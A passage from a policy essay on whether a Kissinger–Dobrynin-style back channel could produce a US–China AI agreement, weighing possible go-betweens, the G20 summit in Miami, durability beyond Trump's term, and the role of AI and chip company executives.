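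These positions leave room for a narrow bilateral deal, since Trump objects mainly to global rules. But Kissinger and Dobrynin negotiated for two governments that both wanted limits and disagreed about which weapons to include. A back channel can do little when a president does not want a limit, except perhaps show him privately what he could get in return for accepting one.

Whether such deals outlast a leader depends on the political and institutional support the leader has built for them. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's senior diplomat, Wang Yi, for long private talks in Vienna, Malta, Bangkok and Beijing. Those talks helped prepare the summits at which Biden and Xi agreed to hold the Geneva meeting and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Both the channel and the Geneva dialogue ended with Biden's term. Nixon's ABM Treaty, by contrast,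 had the approval of 88 senators and a commission to oversee it, and it outlasted him by almost three decades. The Vladivostok accord had neither, but the next president returned to its numbers because Moscow would accept no others.

Trump's term ends in January 2029, while Xi has no fixed term. Brezhnev had no fixed term either, and he negotiated over strategic weapons with three American presidents. Chinese officials therefore have reason to ask for written commitments and some sign that Congress supports them. The AI agreements of 2026 have no such support and little text to preserve.

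At the G20 summit in Miami, AI would have to compete with trade for Trump and Xi's attention. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that Washington had cut back the G20 agenda, leaving more room for the two leaders' meeting. But AsiaOne expects that they will have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce there. They could fit in an AI text if staff had already drafted it. Otherwise, they would probably repeat their general statements about AI.

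### Who could be Dobrynin

Dobrynin was useful because he lived in Washington, stayed for 24 years, and could get an answer from the Soviet leadership. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also lives in Washington. According to ifeng, he and Bessent spoke at the same dinner in New York in November, where Xie called for cooperation and careful handling of differences. It is less clear whether he could explore a concession on AI without detailed instructions from Beijing.

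He Lifeng is the more plausible candidate. He belongs to the Politburo, has worked with Xi for decades and meets Bessent regularly. But he lives in Beijing, and both he and Bessent specialise in economics, so neither would easily notice that a small change in a definition had exempted a whole class of training runs. They would need a few technical people who knew about the channel from the start. Kissinger's carelessness over submarines is the best argument for accepting the small loss of secrecy this would involve.

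A third country could carry the first messages. Kissinger arranged his secret visit to Beijing in July 1971 through Pakistan, whose president both governments trusted. Singapore or Switzerland might do the same for talks on AI. A secret channel may already exist. Very few Americans knew what Kissinger and Dobrynin were discussing in the spring of 1971, and anyone judging by the official talks would have thought SALT was making no progress.

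### Whether company heads belong in the room

An AI agreement would bind private companies whose staff know much more than any official about what the newest models can do. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman could tell a president whether a proposed limit would stop dangerous training or only hinder it, and how quickly their companies could comply.

They would have a financial interest in the answer. A developer with a strong model might favour a cap that kept competitors from catching up, and a chip maker might oppose any limit on sales. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attended the Beijing and Washington summits while his company wanted permission to sell more chips to China. According to The Straits Times, Nvidia's board was investigating him in November over a reported relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset.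 China called the spying accusations a smear, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that secrets had been compromised. Whatever the facts, the affair shows how vulnerable an executive can be, and how easily a scandal about one could spread to the talks.

Chinese executives, unlike American ones, could hardly contradict their government in front of the other side. A meeting with company heads from both countries could therefore give Beijing an independent view of American disagreements without giving Washington a comparable view of Chinese ones.

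Kennedy's handling of the Joint Chiefs in 1963 may be a better model. He kept them out of the Moscow talks but needed their support to win over the Senate, so he negotiated with them at home. AI companies have similar expertise and a similar power to obstruct an agreement, and they would probably ask for safeguards of their own, such as freedom to continue research the treaty did not cover. Before making an offer to Beijing, a president should find out which safeguards the companies would require in return for their support, and have engineers who do not work for the companies check whether those safeguards are worth granting.
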